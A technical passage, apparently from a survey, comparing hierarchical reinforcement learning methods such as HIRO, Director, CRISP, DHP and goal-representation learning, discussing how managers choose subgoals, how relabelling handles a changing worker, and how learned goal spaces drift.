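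The near-zero scores for the learned goal space also come from a setting that strongly favours raw coordinates. The ant's position already measures its progress through a maze, whereas an encoder has to learn such a measure while the worker is training on its output. In an Atari game, by contrast, a raw goal would be a target value for every pixel on the screen. The result supports the narrower conclusion that, when useful coordinates are available, replacing them with an encoder trained from scratch can leave the worker without a clear reward early in training.

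Srivastava and Jerath later reported lower success rates for HIRO in *S3* (2026), with 0.79 on Maze, 0.13 on Push and 0.06 on Fall after training for 5 million steps with five random seeds. These figures are not directly comparable with the 2018 ones, which come from the best policy found in up to 10 million steps. The reward may also have differed. The 2018 navigation tasks gave a reward at every step based on distance from the target, while Srivastava and Jerath describe the reward in Ant Maze as typically sparse. Still, the 2018 paper reported good performance after only a few million steps, so shorter training alone seems unlikely to explain the drop on Push and Fall.

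### How much the correction contributed

The 2018 experiments included a version of HIRO that trained on its old records without relabelling them, and it often did quite well. Relabelling helped significantly on the harder tasks, Push and Fall, but much of HIRO's success evidently did not depend on it. One possible reason is that a goal in raw coordinates sets the same target for every version of the worker. Once the worker can reach most goals, further training changes its responses less, and recent records stay roughly accurate.

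Another version removed the non-stationarity completely by training the worker for 2 million steps on random goals, then freezing it before training the manager. This version did better than full HIRO on Gather, which *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* takes as a sign that the correction is still imperfect. It did worse on the harder navigation tasks, probably because the worker needs different skills at different stages and a frozen worker cannot learn them.

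A third version relabelled the *worker's* records with random goals, so that the worker could learn about many goals from a single movement. Training sped up at first but soon levelled off. The paper suggests that this happened because the worker had to learn to reach almost any goal instead of only those the manager sends. A flat policy with no manager made almost no progress on any of the tasks.

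HIRO also relied on information that many agents lack. It received the exact positions and velocities of the ant's body and joints, the current time step and, in the navigation tasks, the location of the target. The researchers restricted goals to the positional measurements and set the range for each by hand, allowing up to 10 units of horizontal movement in either direction, for example, but only 0.5 units of vertical movement. These choices ruled out many useless goals before training began. The paper describes HIRO as general because it needs no task-specific goal space. This is true within this family of robots, but an agent that sees only camera images would not have these measurements to use as goals.

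### Hindsight relabelling

Hierarchical Actor-Critic, which Levy, Platt and Saenko introduced in 2017, uses a simpler label. It replaces the original goal with the state the worker reached, as though the manager had requested that state. In the example on the line, the label becomes 1.

This makes the record true of an ideal worker, which would reach position 1 when given that goal. The record is not yet true of the current worker, which responds to the goal 1 by moving to 0.5 and then to 0.75, and so misses the reward. The label stays the same as the worker changes, and it becomes accurate only as the worker becomes competent. HIRO's label is meant to suit the current worker, so HIRO has to search for a new label as the worker changes.

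In *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023) compared HIRO's relabelling with hindsight relabelling on a U-shaped ant maze. Both led to faster learning than training without relabelling, and HIRO's did better than hindsight. The 2018 table provides similar evidence. Its version of FeUdal's manager rule replaced each goal with a random sample close to the achieved change, which is almost the hindsight label, and it succeeded in 56% of trials on Push but hardly ever on Maze or Fall.

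The assumption of a competent worker seems to matter more as tasks get harder. In *CRISP* (2026), Singh and Namboodiri found that Hierarchical Actor-Critic did well on a simple maze but failed on harder robotic tasks. They attribute the failures to subgoals that the actual worker could not carry out well.

Wang and colleagues point out that HIRO's own label has a weakness too. HIRO scores it using the recorded states, which the current worker might never have visited. In the example, HIRO scored the second step for the goal 1.25 from position 0.5, although the current worker would already have been at 0.625. These discrepancies can build up over a longer interval.

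Wang and colleagues tried to remove them by training a model of the environment to predict where the current worker would have gone. The change had no significant effect on performance, possibly because the model's own errors also built up from step to step. They found that relabelling could produce goals unlike any the manager had sent, which made training less stable. Moving each old goal only part of the way towards its new label helped, but the result was sensitive to the size of the move.

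### Fixing the duration of a command

The worker also gets faster as it learns, which can make old records misleading even if the worker still reaches the same places. Suppose a lift stops at the agent's floor every 30 steps, the manager's subgoal is the lift door, and the subgoal ends on arrival. A slow worker might arrive after 25 steps and a fast one after 10. Even with the same subgoal, the manager would then make its next decision with the lift in a different position.

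*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Timed Subgoals* (2021) describes a method called HiTS, in which the manager outputs a subgoal and a number of steps, and the worker pursues the subgoal for exactly that long. With the command "lift door, 30 steps", the manager makes its next decision after 30 steps, when the lift is there, whether the worker is fast or slow. HIRO also waits a fixed number of steps between goals, but it uses the same interval for every goal, while the HiTS manager can choose a different interval for each subgoal.

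The manager's reward is the discounted task reward collected over the interval, minus a fixed penalty for each subgoal. Without the penalty, the manager could send a new subgoal at every step and take over the worker's job.

HiTS targets sample-efficient learning in environments that change while the agent acts, such as the one with the lift. However, a fixed duration does not help a worker that never reaches the door, so the manager still has to cope with changes in what the worker can do. HiTS also assumes that the part of the state under the agent's direct control affects the rest only occasionally. An agent that occasionally presses a button fits this assumption better than one that constantly pushes a heavy object.

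### Preferring predictable subgoals

S3, which Srivastava and Jerath presented at the Adaptive and Learning Agents workshop in 2026, leaves the old records largely as they are and changes what the manager learns to prefer. In their example, the manager can send the worker through a narrow doorway or to a nearby hallway junction. The worker can reach both, but it reaches the junction more reliably, so S3 steers the manager towards the junction.

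S3 trains a network to predict where the worker will be c steps after receiving a given subgoal in a given state. The network outputs a mixture of several Gaussian distributions, so it can represent distinct outcomes such as passing through a doorway and getting stuck at the frame. S3 then measures the total variance of the prediction. If the worker ends at position 0 half the time and at position 4 the other half, the variance is 4, even though neither outcome has any spread of its own. If the worker always ends within a few tenths of position 3, the variance is close to zero.

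The manager's reward includes a term based on the difference in variance between successive subgoals. These differences largely cancel over an episode, which is a standard technique called potential-based reward shaping. Srivastava and Jerath argue that the term therefore gives the manager more frequent feedback without changing which policy is best. This is hard to reconcile with their description of S3 as making subgoal selection risk-averse. If the best policy is unchanged, the extra reward can help the manager find it sooner but should not make a fully trained manager more cautious.

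Adding S3 to HRAC, a method that restricts subgoals to places within a set number of steps, gave a 37% success rate on Ant Fall, compared with 6% for HIRO and 0% for HRAC alone. On Ant Push, the rates were 19% with S3, 13% for HIRO and 18% for HRAC alone, with standard errors of at least 10 percentage points. The three methods were about equal on Ant Maze. S3 therefore clearly helped only on Ant Fall, where a small error in placing the block can ruin the whole attempt. Although S3 chooses predictable subgoals, it still failed in most Ant Fall trials.

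### Matching subgoals to the current worker

CRISP uses expert demonstrations to keep the manager's subgoals within the worker's current reach. It resets a simulator to the start of a demonstration and gives the worker each successive state as a subgoal, with c steps to reach it from the start. If the worker first fails at the fourth state, CRISP records the third as a suitable subgoal, resets the simulator to that state and continues from there. This procedure divides a demonstration into many short stages for a weak worker and fewer, longer ones for a better worker.

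CRISP repeats this at intervals during training, each time replacing the outdated subgoals instead of relabelling them. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the recorded subgoals from the manager's own. The manager learns both from the task reward and by trying to produce subgoals that the discriminator cannot tell apart from the recorded ones.

Singh and Namboodiri tested CRISP on six simulated tasks, including a maze, rope manipulation and a kitchen, and report success rates more than 40% higher than those of the baselines. The most informative baseline is Relay Policy Learning, which also used demonstrations but cut them at fixed intervals. CRISP beat it on every task, which suggests that adapting the cuts to the worker adds to the benefit of having demonstrations.

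They also measured the distance between the manager's subgoals and the states that the worker reached. This distance stayed lower than in a plain hierarchical agent throughout training, which they interpret as reduced non-stationarity. The measure is indirect, because a manager could also keep the distance low by requesting only tiny movements. Plots make this unlikely, since they show the subgoals moving further from the agent as training went on. But the plain agent had no demonstrations, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of the adaptive cuts.

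On a physical robot arm, CRISP succeeded in 60% of trials at picking and placing an object, 60% at a bin task and 50% at rope manipulation. A variant that imitated the recorded subgoals directly, without a discriminator, succeeded in 80% of pick-and-place trials but only 30% on each of the other two tasks. Relay Policy Learning made no progress on the real robot. CRISP needs 28 demonstrations for the kitchen task and 100 for each of the other tasks, as well as a simulator that it can reset to any demonstrated state.

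### Ending the episode when a subgoal fails

In HIRO, the manager sends its next goal after c steps, wherever the worker has ended up. In *Strict Subgoal Execution* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the manager chooses another subgoal only once the worker comes within a set distance of the current one. The worker can use all the steps left in the episode to get there. If it fails, the episode ends and the manager gets zero reward for that decision.

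A successful record then links a subgoal to arrival at that subgoal, and that link stays correct however the worker changes. Records of failure can still go out of date, since a subgoal that ended an episode early in training may be easy later. Strict execution therefore narrows the non-stationarity to whether the worker arrives and how long it takes. It also uses hindsight. If the worker misses its subgoal but has reached a point along the way, the agent stores an additional record with that point as the subgoal.

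Such a severe rule would leave an untrained agent with few successes to learn from, so the method adds two aids. A separate exploration policy splits its choices equally among the final goal, the subgoal with the highest estimated value, and a rarely visited area. A planner also breaks every subgoal into a chain of waypoints on a map, and it avoids areas where the worker often gets stuck by giving them a higher path weight. The best setting doubles the weight of an area where 40% of visits end in failure and leaves the weight unchanged where 10% do.

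Hwang and colleagues compared the method with HIRO and six other baselines on nine long tasks with ant robots and robot arms, and it did best on all of them. The lead was clearest in tasks with intermediate objectives. In one, the ant had to collect two keys before going to the final goal, although the environment never listed the keys as goals. The trained manager completed the task with three subgoals, one for each key and one for the goal.

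In that task, replacing strict execution with a fixed number of steps per subgoal stopped the agent from learning at all. This is good evidence that the rule matters within this design, but it doesn't show that the rule would fix HIRO's problem, since HIRO has neither the map nor the exploration policy. The comparison with other methods also favored strict execution, which used the best settings from the researchers' ablations, while the baselines ran from their authors' code.

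The method counts visits and failures in each cell of a grid over the goal space, which is practical only when the space has few dimensions. With ten divisions per dimension, a two-dimensional maze needs 100 cells, but a 30-dimensional goal space would need 10^30. Hwang and colleagues suggest that clusters in a learned goal space could replace the grid.

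## How does Director choose goals inside a learned world model?

Director learns its world model from images. The model is a network that predicts what will follow each action, and Director uses the network's internal states as goals. HIRO instead takes its goals from a robot's exact position and joint angles, which an agent with only a camera does not have. Hafner and colleagues train the world model at the same time as an autoencoder that compresses states into short codes, a manager that picks codes, and a worker that chooses actions.

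### The world model

The world model is of a type called a recurrent state space model. It summarises the agent's observations so far in a latent state s_t, a vector of 1024 numbers. It has four networks:

- The representation network computes s_t from the previous state, the last action and the new image.
- The dynamics network predicts s_t from the previous state and action alone.
- The decoder turns s_t back into an image.
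- The reward predictor estimates the task reward from the state.

The training loss is the sum of the error in the decoded image, the error in the predicted reward, and a penalty for any mismatch between the first two networks' distributions over s_t. The penalty trains the dynamics network to predict s_t before the image at step t is available. The agent can then run that network forward without any images to produce an imagined rollout, a sequence of predicted states and rewards.

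### Compressing states into codes

Director trains a goal autoencoder on states from the replay buffer so that the manager doesn't have to output all 1024 numbers itself, which would mean searching a huge continuous space. The encoder turns each state into a code of eight categorical variables with eight possible values each, such as (3, 1, 8, 2, 2, 5, 7, 4). There are 8^8, or about 16.8 million, possible codes. The autoencoder's decoder, which is separate from the image decoder, expands a code z into a full 1024-dimensional state.

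The autoencoder minimises

‖dec(z) − s_t‖² + β KL[enc(z | s_t) ‖ p(z)].

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution over codes is from uniform. This term encourages the encoder to use all the available codes.

A single categorical variable would need roughly one category for every distinct state, and the manager could not apply what it learned about one category to another. With eight variables, two codes can share seven of their values, so the manager can generalise from one to the other.

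### What the manager is paid for

Every eight steps, the manager takes the current state as input and outputs a probability distribution for each of the eight variables. The agent samples a code from these distributions and decodes it into a target state, which the worker pursues until the next code arrives. The target can be much more than eight steps away. Hafner and colleagues found that the manager often learned to pick the most distant goals that the worker could achieve.

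The manager maximises task reward plus an exploration bonus, with weights of 1.0 and 0.1 after normalisation. The bonus is the autoencoder's reconstruction error for the state that the agent reaches. Since the autoencoder trains on past experience, this error is higher for unfamiliar states. Without the bonus, the agent might keep returning to common states, because the worker has practised reaching those most.

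### Why imagined experience needs no relabelling

HIRO relabels old records because they contain goals that the manager sent to earlier versions of the worker. Director's replay buffer stores images, actions and task rewards, but no goals. Director trains its world model on this data, which stays accurate however the worker changes.

To train the two policies, Director starts from stored states and uses its world model to predict 16 steps ahead, with the *current* manager choosing goals and the *current* worker choosing actions. In the earlier example of a worker on a line, the world model would learn from stored data that a step of 0.5 from position 0 leads to position 0.5, and Director would use the model to predict where the current worker goes when it receives the goal. The policies therefore learn on-policy, even though the model learns from old data.

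The manager learns from every eighth imagined state, with the rewards in between added up. A 16-step rollout therefore contains only two of its decisions, and a learned value function estimates the rewards after the rollout ends. For the worker, Director cuts the rollout into eight-step pieces, each with a single goal. The worker's value function estimates later goal rewards as if the goal never changed, so the worker can learn to approach goals more than eight steps away.

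Longer rollouts would cover more decisions but be less accurate. *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott, 2024) puts the reasonable maximum for this type of model at around 15 to 20 steps, because its errors accumulate. On-policy imagination does not remove all non-stationarity, because the manager's value function still has to adjust as the worker improves. Errors in the world model can also distort what both levels learn.

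### Why the worker sees the decoded state

The manager chooses a code, but the worker receives only the decoded target. This matters because the autoencoder keeps changing during training, so a code's meaning can change too. Suppose a code stands for a view of a purple wall and later for a view of a brown wall. A worker that received the code itself would keep heading for the purple wall until it relearned what the code meant. Director's worker instead receives a description of the brown wall, which it may already know how to approach.

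Hafner and colleagues describe the worker's learning as approximately decoupled from the autoencoder, but the manager must relearn what a code does whenever the decoder changes. Changes in the world model's state space can affect both levels.

### The max-cosine reward

The worker's goal reward compares the target g with the next state s_{t+1}:

r_t = (g/m) · (s_{t+1}/m), where m = max(‖g‖, ‖s_{t+1}‖).

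Director's version of cosine similarity divides both vectors by the longer of their two lengths, whereas an ordinary cosine divides each vector by its own length. The worker therefore has to match the goal's length as well as its direction.

| State reached | Length | Max-cosine reward | Plain cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 25/25 = 1 | 1 |
| (6, 8) | 10 | 50/100 = 0.5 | 1 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 2.5/25 = 0.1 | 1 |

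The last row shows the shortcut that the max-cosine reward prevents. Under the plain cosine, a worker could stay near the origin of the latent space and satisfy any goal by moving slightly in the right direction. If the next goal were (4, −3), a worker at (0.3, 0.4) could earn the full reward by moving to (0.4, −0.3), a distance of about 0.7. A worker that had reached (3, 4) would have to move about 7.1 to reach the new target. With max-cosine, the worker near the origin never earns more than 0.1 for either goal.

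The worker learns from this reward alone, as HIRO's does.

### Mazes and coloured pads

Hafner and colleagues compared Director with DreamerV2 and Plan2Explore, two non-hierarchical agents that also use world models. They built Director on DreamerV2's code. Plan2Explore earns a bonus for visiting states where several predictive models disagree. This bonus had the same weight as Director's exploration bonus, so the comparison partly separates the effect of hierarchy from that of exploration.

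The first test used four ant mazes of increasing size. The ant, a four-legged robot, had a first-person camera and sensors for its own body, and the walls had different colours to help it find its way. Unlike HIRO's ant, it received no coordinates. Each episode lasted 3,000 steps, and the robot received a reward only while touching the goal object.

Director learned to reach the goal reliably in all four mazes, while DreamerV2 succeeded only in the smallest. Plan2Explore made some early progress there but did not converge on a good solution, because its chaotic movements often flipped the robot over.

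In the second test, Visual Pin Pad, the agent moves a black square over coloured pads instead of controlling legs. It earns 10 points for activating all the pads in the correct order and nothing for a partial sequence. The screen shows the pads activated so far, so the task does not require long-term memory. DreamerV2 sometimes found the sequence with three pads but failed with more. Plan2Explore did well with three, earned some reward with four, struggled with five and failed completely with six. Director found the sequence in all four versions.

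These results, averaged over five random seeds, are strong evidence that Director as a whole can solve tasks that both flat agents failed, but it differs from each of them in more than its goal channel.

### Standard benchmarks, with and without task reward

"Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels" tests Director on standard benchmarks, most of which need little long-range planning, to see whether the hierarchy hurts performance where it isn't needed. The benchmarks include 55 Atari games, 20 tasks of controlling simulated bodies from images, the survival game Crafter, and 3D tasks from DMLab.

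Hafner and colleagues tested two versions of Director. The standard version, whose worker learned only from the goal reward, learned successfully across many of the tasks. In the second version, the worker also learned from the task reward, at half the weight of the goal reward. This version closed the remaining performance gap to DreamerV2 and achieved a higher human-normalized median score on Atari.

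As with FeUdal Networks, the version without task reward is more informative about the channel. The remaining gap suggests that eight-step goals left out some details the worker needed.

### Removing parts of the design

Hafner and colleagues also changed three components, one at a time.

Director's manager normally chooses a code, which the autoencoder decodes into a goal. Having the manager output 1024-dimensional goals directly worked surprisingly well in some environments but failed where rewards were sparser, probably because the manager's search became too hard. The codes therefore seem to matter most when the manager gets little feedback.

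"Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels" compared max-cosine as a goal reward with two versions of the inner product and with negative straight-line distance, as used in HIRO. All three rewards based on inner products did well, while distance did substantially worse. The comparison did not include plain cosine, so no reported result supports the objection that it lets the worker stay near the origin. One of the successful alternatives even rewarded overshooting, as it would give a reward of 2 for reaching (6, 8) when the goal was (3, 4).

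Hafner and colleagues suggest that inner products work better because zeros in the goal remove the corresponding parts of the state from the reward. This is only partly true of max-cosine. With a goal of (3, 0), moving from state (3, 0) to (3, 4) leaves the inner product at 9 but lowers the max-cosine reward from 1 to 0.36, because the new state is longer than the goal.

The Director experiments compared giving the exploration bonus to the manager, the worker, both or neither. In the ant maze, the agent learned only if the manager received the bonus. Giving it to the worker as well made the results worse, because the leg movements became too chaotic. The agent did not need the bonus on the standard benchmarks. The goal channel was therefore not enough to solve the mazes without also rewarding the manager for sending the worker somewhere new.

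### What the decoded goals show

Since Director's goals are states of the world model, the image decoder can turn them into pictures. In the medium-sized ant maze, the pictures show that the manager first targets a purple wall in the middle of the maze, then the reward object, and then the brown wall behind it, a goal that brings the robot onto the object. The manager used more intermediate goals early in training and fewer as the worker learned to travel further.

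In Crafter, the decoded goals show larger counts of wood and stone in the inventory display at the bottom of the screen. Later they show a cave where the agent can find stone and, as night falls, a small cave or island where it can hide from monsters. The manager specifies the surrounding landscape less precisely.

Other goals are less informative to an observer. In Pong, the decoded picture shows a higher score at the top of the screen, which the worker achieves by outplaying its opponent. The picture accurately shows the outcome the manager has chosen, but not how the worker will play. This example also shows that a worker can learn a task without receiving the task reward directly, because a goal that contains the score provides much the same information. Hafner and colleagues found that the manager often leaves the details to the worker in this way when a task is easy for the worker.

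In a similar DMLab example, the manager targets the animation that appears when the agent collects the reward object and teleports to a new place, so the goal is a consequence of success rather than a step towards it.

A decoded picture can also leave out part of a goal or include details that do not matter. For a walking robot, the decoded goals showed a body leaning forward with both feet off the ground. The underlying vector probably also encodes a high forward speed, which a still image cannot show. In another DMLab task, the decoded goals showed balloons to collect in front of particular wall textures, but the worker reached the balloons whatever the walls looked like.

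### Limits of the 2022 design

Hafner and colleagues kept Director simple and listed several limitations that result. The manager treats its codes as arbitrary actions, without using the fact that they represent states. It changes goals every eight steps, even if the worker has already reached the current one or the task needs precise timing. Each goal specifies an entire state, although only part of it may be relevant. The world model predicts one step at a time, so adding more levels of hierarchy would require exponentially longer training sequences. They also left open why Director works so well, beyond what the ablations show.

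### Predicting where a goal will lead

*Forecaster* (Jiralerspong, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a second world model to Director so that the manager can look ahead before choosing a goal. Given a state and a goal, this model predicts the agent's state eight steps later and the reward it will have collected by then. The manager samples several goals, predicts the result of each, and repeats this from every predicted state to build a tree. It then sends the worker the first goal on the path with the highest predicted reward.

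Forecaster learned as well as Director in the small ant maze and faster in the medium one. An agent trained in the small maze learned faster in the medium one when the researchers transferred the new model along with the manager and worker. They tested only these two mazes, and goals still changed every eight steps.

The second model learns from stored records of a starting state, a goal and the state eight steps later. Old records show how an earlier version of the worker responded to the goal. Director avoided this problem, but Forecaster's algorithm has no step that corrects for it.

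Schiewer and colleagues avoided that dependence by building their higher-level model from fixed stretches of experience, regardless of what the policies could do. Their agent made decisions at two levels but did not beat standard methods on final returns. They attributed much of the difficulty to model exploitation, in which a policy finds actions that earn high rewards in an inaccurate model but not in the environment.

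### Splitting a route into reachable pieces

Discrete Hierarchical Planning (DHP; Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri, 2025) keeps Director's type of world model and its goal-reaching worker but replaces the manager with a planner. The planner starts from a distant goal and works backwards to something the worker can do now. Given the current state and the final goal, it proposes a state in between, then splits each half in the same way, producing a tree of smaller and smaller tasks.

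DHP tests whether a task is small enough by running the worker in imagination for a fixed number of steps and applying Director's max-cosine measure to its final state. If the result exceeds 0.7, the task counts as reachable and earns a reward of 1. Earlier planners minimised an estimate of the distance between states, which is hard to learn because it depends on how well the current policy moves between them. DHP's yes-or-no test requires accurate knowledge only of nearby states.

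The return for splitting a task is

G = min(R₁ + γG₁, R₂ + γG₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the rewards for the two halves, G₁ and G₂ are the returns from splitting them further, and γ is 0.95. If both halves are reachable, the return is 1. If the planner needs a second level of splits, it is 0.95, and with a third it is about 0.90, so shorter plans score higher.

Taking the minimum of the two returns prevents the planner from earning reward without making progress. If the planner proposes the current state as the subgoal, the first half is trivial and earns 1, while the second half is the whole original task. Adding the returns would give a reward of 1 immediately, whereas the minimum stays at 0 until the planner has solved the second half too.

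DHP also narrows the choice of subgoals from all the states the agent has seen to plausible midpoints between the start and end of a task. Its decoder receives the start and end along with the code, and it trains on states that lay midway between two others in past experience. When acting, the agent repeatedly splits only the first part of the route until it finds a subgoal within the worker's reach.

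In a maze of 25 rooms, DHP reached the goal in 99% of trials, with an average path of 71 steps. The best earlier method, which planned by estimated distance, reached it in 82% of trials and averaged 158 steps. The baseline figures come from an earlier paper, and the comparison does not include Director. The task also differs from Director's mazes because the agent receives an image of its goal instead of having to find the reward.

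The ablations give firmer evidence for the reachability test. Sharma and colleagues' agent performed poorly when they gave it a distance-based reward. With a Director-style exploration bonus, the agent tended to find an unfamiliar state and stay near it, which produced poor data for planning. DHP instead rewards unfamiliar transitions and path segments, which led to better plans than either the Director-style bonus or a supplied set of expert trajectories.

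### Goals at several distances

Director's decoder can produce a target that the worker cannot reach from its current state. A second paper by Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri, *Multi-Resolution Skills for HRL Agents* (2025), replaces it with five decoders. Four also take the current state as input and learn to predict states 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps ahead, respectively. The fifth works like Director's and does not take the current state as input. Every eight steps, the manager proposes a goal from each decoder and selects one of the five.

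With the first four decoders, a code stands for a change that is possible from the current state, so it no longer gives the same target in every state. This is similar to a direction in FeUdal Networks, except that the worker still receives a full target state.

The table shows some of the scores, with standard deviations over four random seeds. Higher scores are better. DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, trained four times as often as the other two agents.

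| Task | Director | Multi-Resolution Skills | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 435 ± 129 | 866 ± 29 | 922 ± 6 |
| Quadruped Run | 719 ± 20 | 925 ± 19 | 937 ± 15 |
| Hopper Hop | 380 ± 55 | 511 ± 56 | 487 ± 85 |
| Fetch Push | −52 ± 9 | −36 ± 8 | −87 ± 7 |
| Ant Maze Medium | 2035 ± 470 | 2299 ± 296 | 0 ± 0 |
| Ant Maze Large | 1982 ± 280 | 2224 ± 395 | 0 ± 0 |

The rerun supports the 2022 finding that Director can solve mazes in which a flat Dreamer agent gets no reward. It also shows how much performance Director loses on the first three tasks, which require agile movement and give frequent rewards. The new decoders recover most of that loss, but their lead over Director in the mazes is within the variation between runs.

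Sharma and colleagues tested the fully trained agent with only its fifth decoder, the one like Director's. On Cheetah Run it scored 846, compared with 861 when it could use all five. They attribute the gains to more precise goals, but much of the improvement on this task seems to come from how the varied goals shaped training, not from the precision of the goals that the finished agent sends. On Hopper Hop the same restriction lowered the score from 497 to 401, so precise goals appear to matter more there.

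### Search in place of a trained manager

Some of the newest work finds subgoals by search. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes HWM, an agent with two world models that share a latent space. A high-level planner searches for a sequence of long actions whose predicted end point is close to an image of the goal. The first predicted state in that sequence becomes the subgoal, and a low-level planner searches for the individual actions that reach it. As in Director, a decoder can turn the subgoals into images.

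Repeated search is slow, so *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models* (Xiang and Liu, 2026) again uses a small trained network as the manager. The network takes the current state and the goal and outputs a vector, which the high-level model turns into a subgoal. Xiang and Liu trained only this network, on recorded trajectories, and kept the world models fixed, so the subgoal space could not change during that training.

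The new planner's success rate was 19 to 36 percentage points higher than HWM's on three of four simulated benchmarks and the same on the fourth. Its high-level planning took less than a hundredth of the time, but the whole system ran only 1.28 to 4.39 times as fast. Both planners start from a supplied goal, whereas Director had to find the reward in its mazes by exploring.

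## What makes a learned goal space good, and what keeps it from shifting?

A goal encoder limits which goals the manager can specify. If it maps two states to the same vector, the manager cannot specify one without also allowing the other. Suppose an agent stands at (0, 0) in front of two doors. The door at (−1, 1) leads to a reward of 1, and the door at (1, 1) leads to nothing. An encoder that keeps only the second coordinate maps both doors to 1, so the worker earns its full goal reward at either. If the worker picks a door at random, the agent collects 0.5 on average. If it always goes right, the agent collects nothing, and further training of the manager will not help.

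An encoder's quality is better measured by how much task reward the agent loses because of what the encoder leaves out than by how much information it keeps. For example, if two doors lead to the same room, merging them into one goal loses no reward and leaves the manager with fewer goals to search through.

### Putting a bound on the loss

Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, gave this measure a definition. The same researchers had developed HIRO. They treat the worker as a mapping Ψ that turns a state and a goal vector into a way of behaving for the next c steps. On this view a goal vector identifies a behaviour that the manager can trigger, which is close to Dayan and Hinton's account of a command's meaning. The sub-optimality of the mapping is

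SubOpt(Ψ) = max over s of [V\*(s) − V_hier(s)].

Here V\*(s) is the value of the best policy that may choose any c-step behaviour, and V_hier(s) is the highest value a manager can achieve by sending goals through Ψ. In the door example, without discounting, the gap is 0.5 if the worker picks at random and 1 if it always turns right.

Nobody can compute this gap directly for a large problem, so Nachum and colleagues bound it. In the simplest case the manager sends a goal at every step. For each action, one looks for a goal that makes the worker produce nearly the same next state. The worker may use a different action, provided that the effect is similar. Let ε be the largest mismatch that remains, measured by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Then

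SubOpt(Ψ) ≤ 2γ R_max ε / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max is the largest possible reward in absolute value. When each goal lasts c steps, ε becomes a weighted average of the mismatch over those steps, and the constant simplifies to 2γ R_max / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ^c)).

The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, two policies that start in the same state can differ in value by at most 198. The bound reaches 198 at ε = 0.01 for c = 1, and at ε ≈ 0.096 for c = 10. For any larger ε, the bound is uninformative. It also doesn't account for whether a difference between states affects the reward. If the two doors lead to the same room, merging them doesn't reduce the reward, yet ε is still 1 for a worker that always turns right.

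The result also depends on strong assumptions: rewards depend only on the state, the manager is optimal, and the mismatch stays below ε for every state and behaviour. The version that leads to a training method also assumes that the worker maximises its goal reward perfectly. These assumptions don't hold early in training. The bound also applies only to a fixed encoder, not to one that is still changing.

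### The training objective and its results

To turn the bound into a loss, Nachum and colleagues add a second network. It takes a state and the next c actions and predicts a point u in the goal space. The encoder f and this predictor train together to minimise, for each state s_{t+k} that the agent reached along the way,

D(f(s_{t+k}), u) + log mean[exp(−D(f(s̃), u))],

where D is a distance and the mean runs over states s̃ drawn at random from the replay buffer. The first term pulls the encoding of the reached state towards the prediction. The second pushes the encodings of other states away from it. An encoder that mapped every state to one point would score 0 + log 1 = 0. One that puts the reached state exactly on u and the random states at a distance of 3 scores −3, which is better.

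This objective favours features that depend on what the agent did. A variational autoencoder has to reconstruct the whole observation, including details such as the velocity of each leg joint, which vary a lot but hardly matter for getting through a maze. The practical method averages the loss over the replay buffer, whereas the bound requires a limit on the worst case, so the theory motivates the loss but does not guarantee the trained agent's performance.

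Nachum and colleagues tested the method on simulated ant robots that had to walk through mazes or push blocks. The encoder had only two outputs. In the harder versions, a top-down image of 5 by 5 pixels replaced the robot's coordinates. An "oracle" agent used the true x and y position as its goal space. Except on the simple tasks with a point-shaped robot, only the new method came close to the oracle after 10 million steps, judged by the median of ten runs. Most agents with other learned goal spaces made no progress, including one that learned its goal space end to end from the task reward. In the ant maze, plots of the learned vectors closely resembled a map of the corridor, even when the encoder received images.

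In one task, the ant had to push a small block through the maze. Nachum and colleagues changed either the ant's or the block's coordinates in the observation and measured how far the goal vector moved. It moved much more when they changed the block's coordinates, although early in the episode both changes had an effect. The researchers consider this sensible because the reward depends mainly on the block. But the encoder's loss contains no task reward, so the reward could only have influenced the encoder through the behaviour stored in the replay buffer.

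They also froze an encoder trained in the ant maze and used it to train new policies on a mirrored maze and on the block-pushing task Ant Push. The policies performed well. A frozen encoder cannot drift, so reusing one is a practical way to get a stable goal space when a suitable earlier task exists.

### What changes when the encoder changes

Most of these agents train the encoder and the policies at the same time. For a worker on a line, the encoder might first map each position x to the number x, so the vector 4 stands for position 4. If an update changes the mapping to 2x, the same vector then stands for position 2.

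This changes the task for both the manager and the worker, even though neither policy has changed. When the manager sends 4, it now requests a different place. A worker that goes to position 4 under that goal used to earn a goal reward of 0, the maximum, and now earns −4, because position 4 now has the code 8.

Representation drift is thus separate from the non-stationarity that HIRO corrects, and freezing the worker would not stop it. Drift also affects the worker's training records. An agent can recompute the old goal rewards with the new encoder, but the old goal vectors will then refer to places the manager never chose.

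Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning*, show the effect in an ant maze with image observations. They trained an agent without protection against drift and plotted how it encoded the same kind of route at several stages of training. At 250,000 steps, the correct goal vector for a manager at the start of the maze pointed up in the learned space. At 650,000 steps it pointed right, although the maze and the correct route had not changed.

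Drift also makes an agent's record of where it has been unreliable. Many agents explore by dividing the goal space into cells and counting visits to each. If the encoder moves familiar states into new cells, those states look unexplored, and counts at the edge of the known area may stay low however often the agent goes there.

### Slow features are not a fixed encoder

LESSON, the method that HESS (the agent in the exploration paper just described) builds on, chooses its features by their speed. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Subgoal Representations with Slow Dynamics*, reason that a manager which acts only every c steps should set goals in terms of things that change slowly. The encoder f minimises

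‖f(s_t) − f(s_{t+1})‖² + max(0, m − ‖f(s_t) − f(s_{t+c})‖²).

The first term penalises change in the encoding from one step to the next. The second penalises encodings c steps apart if their squared distance is less than the margin m.

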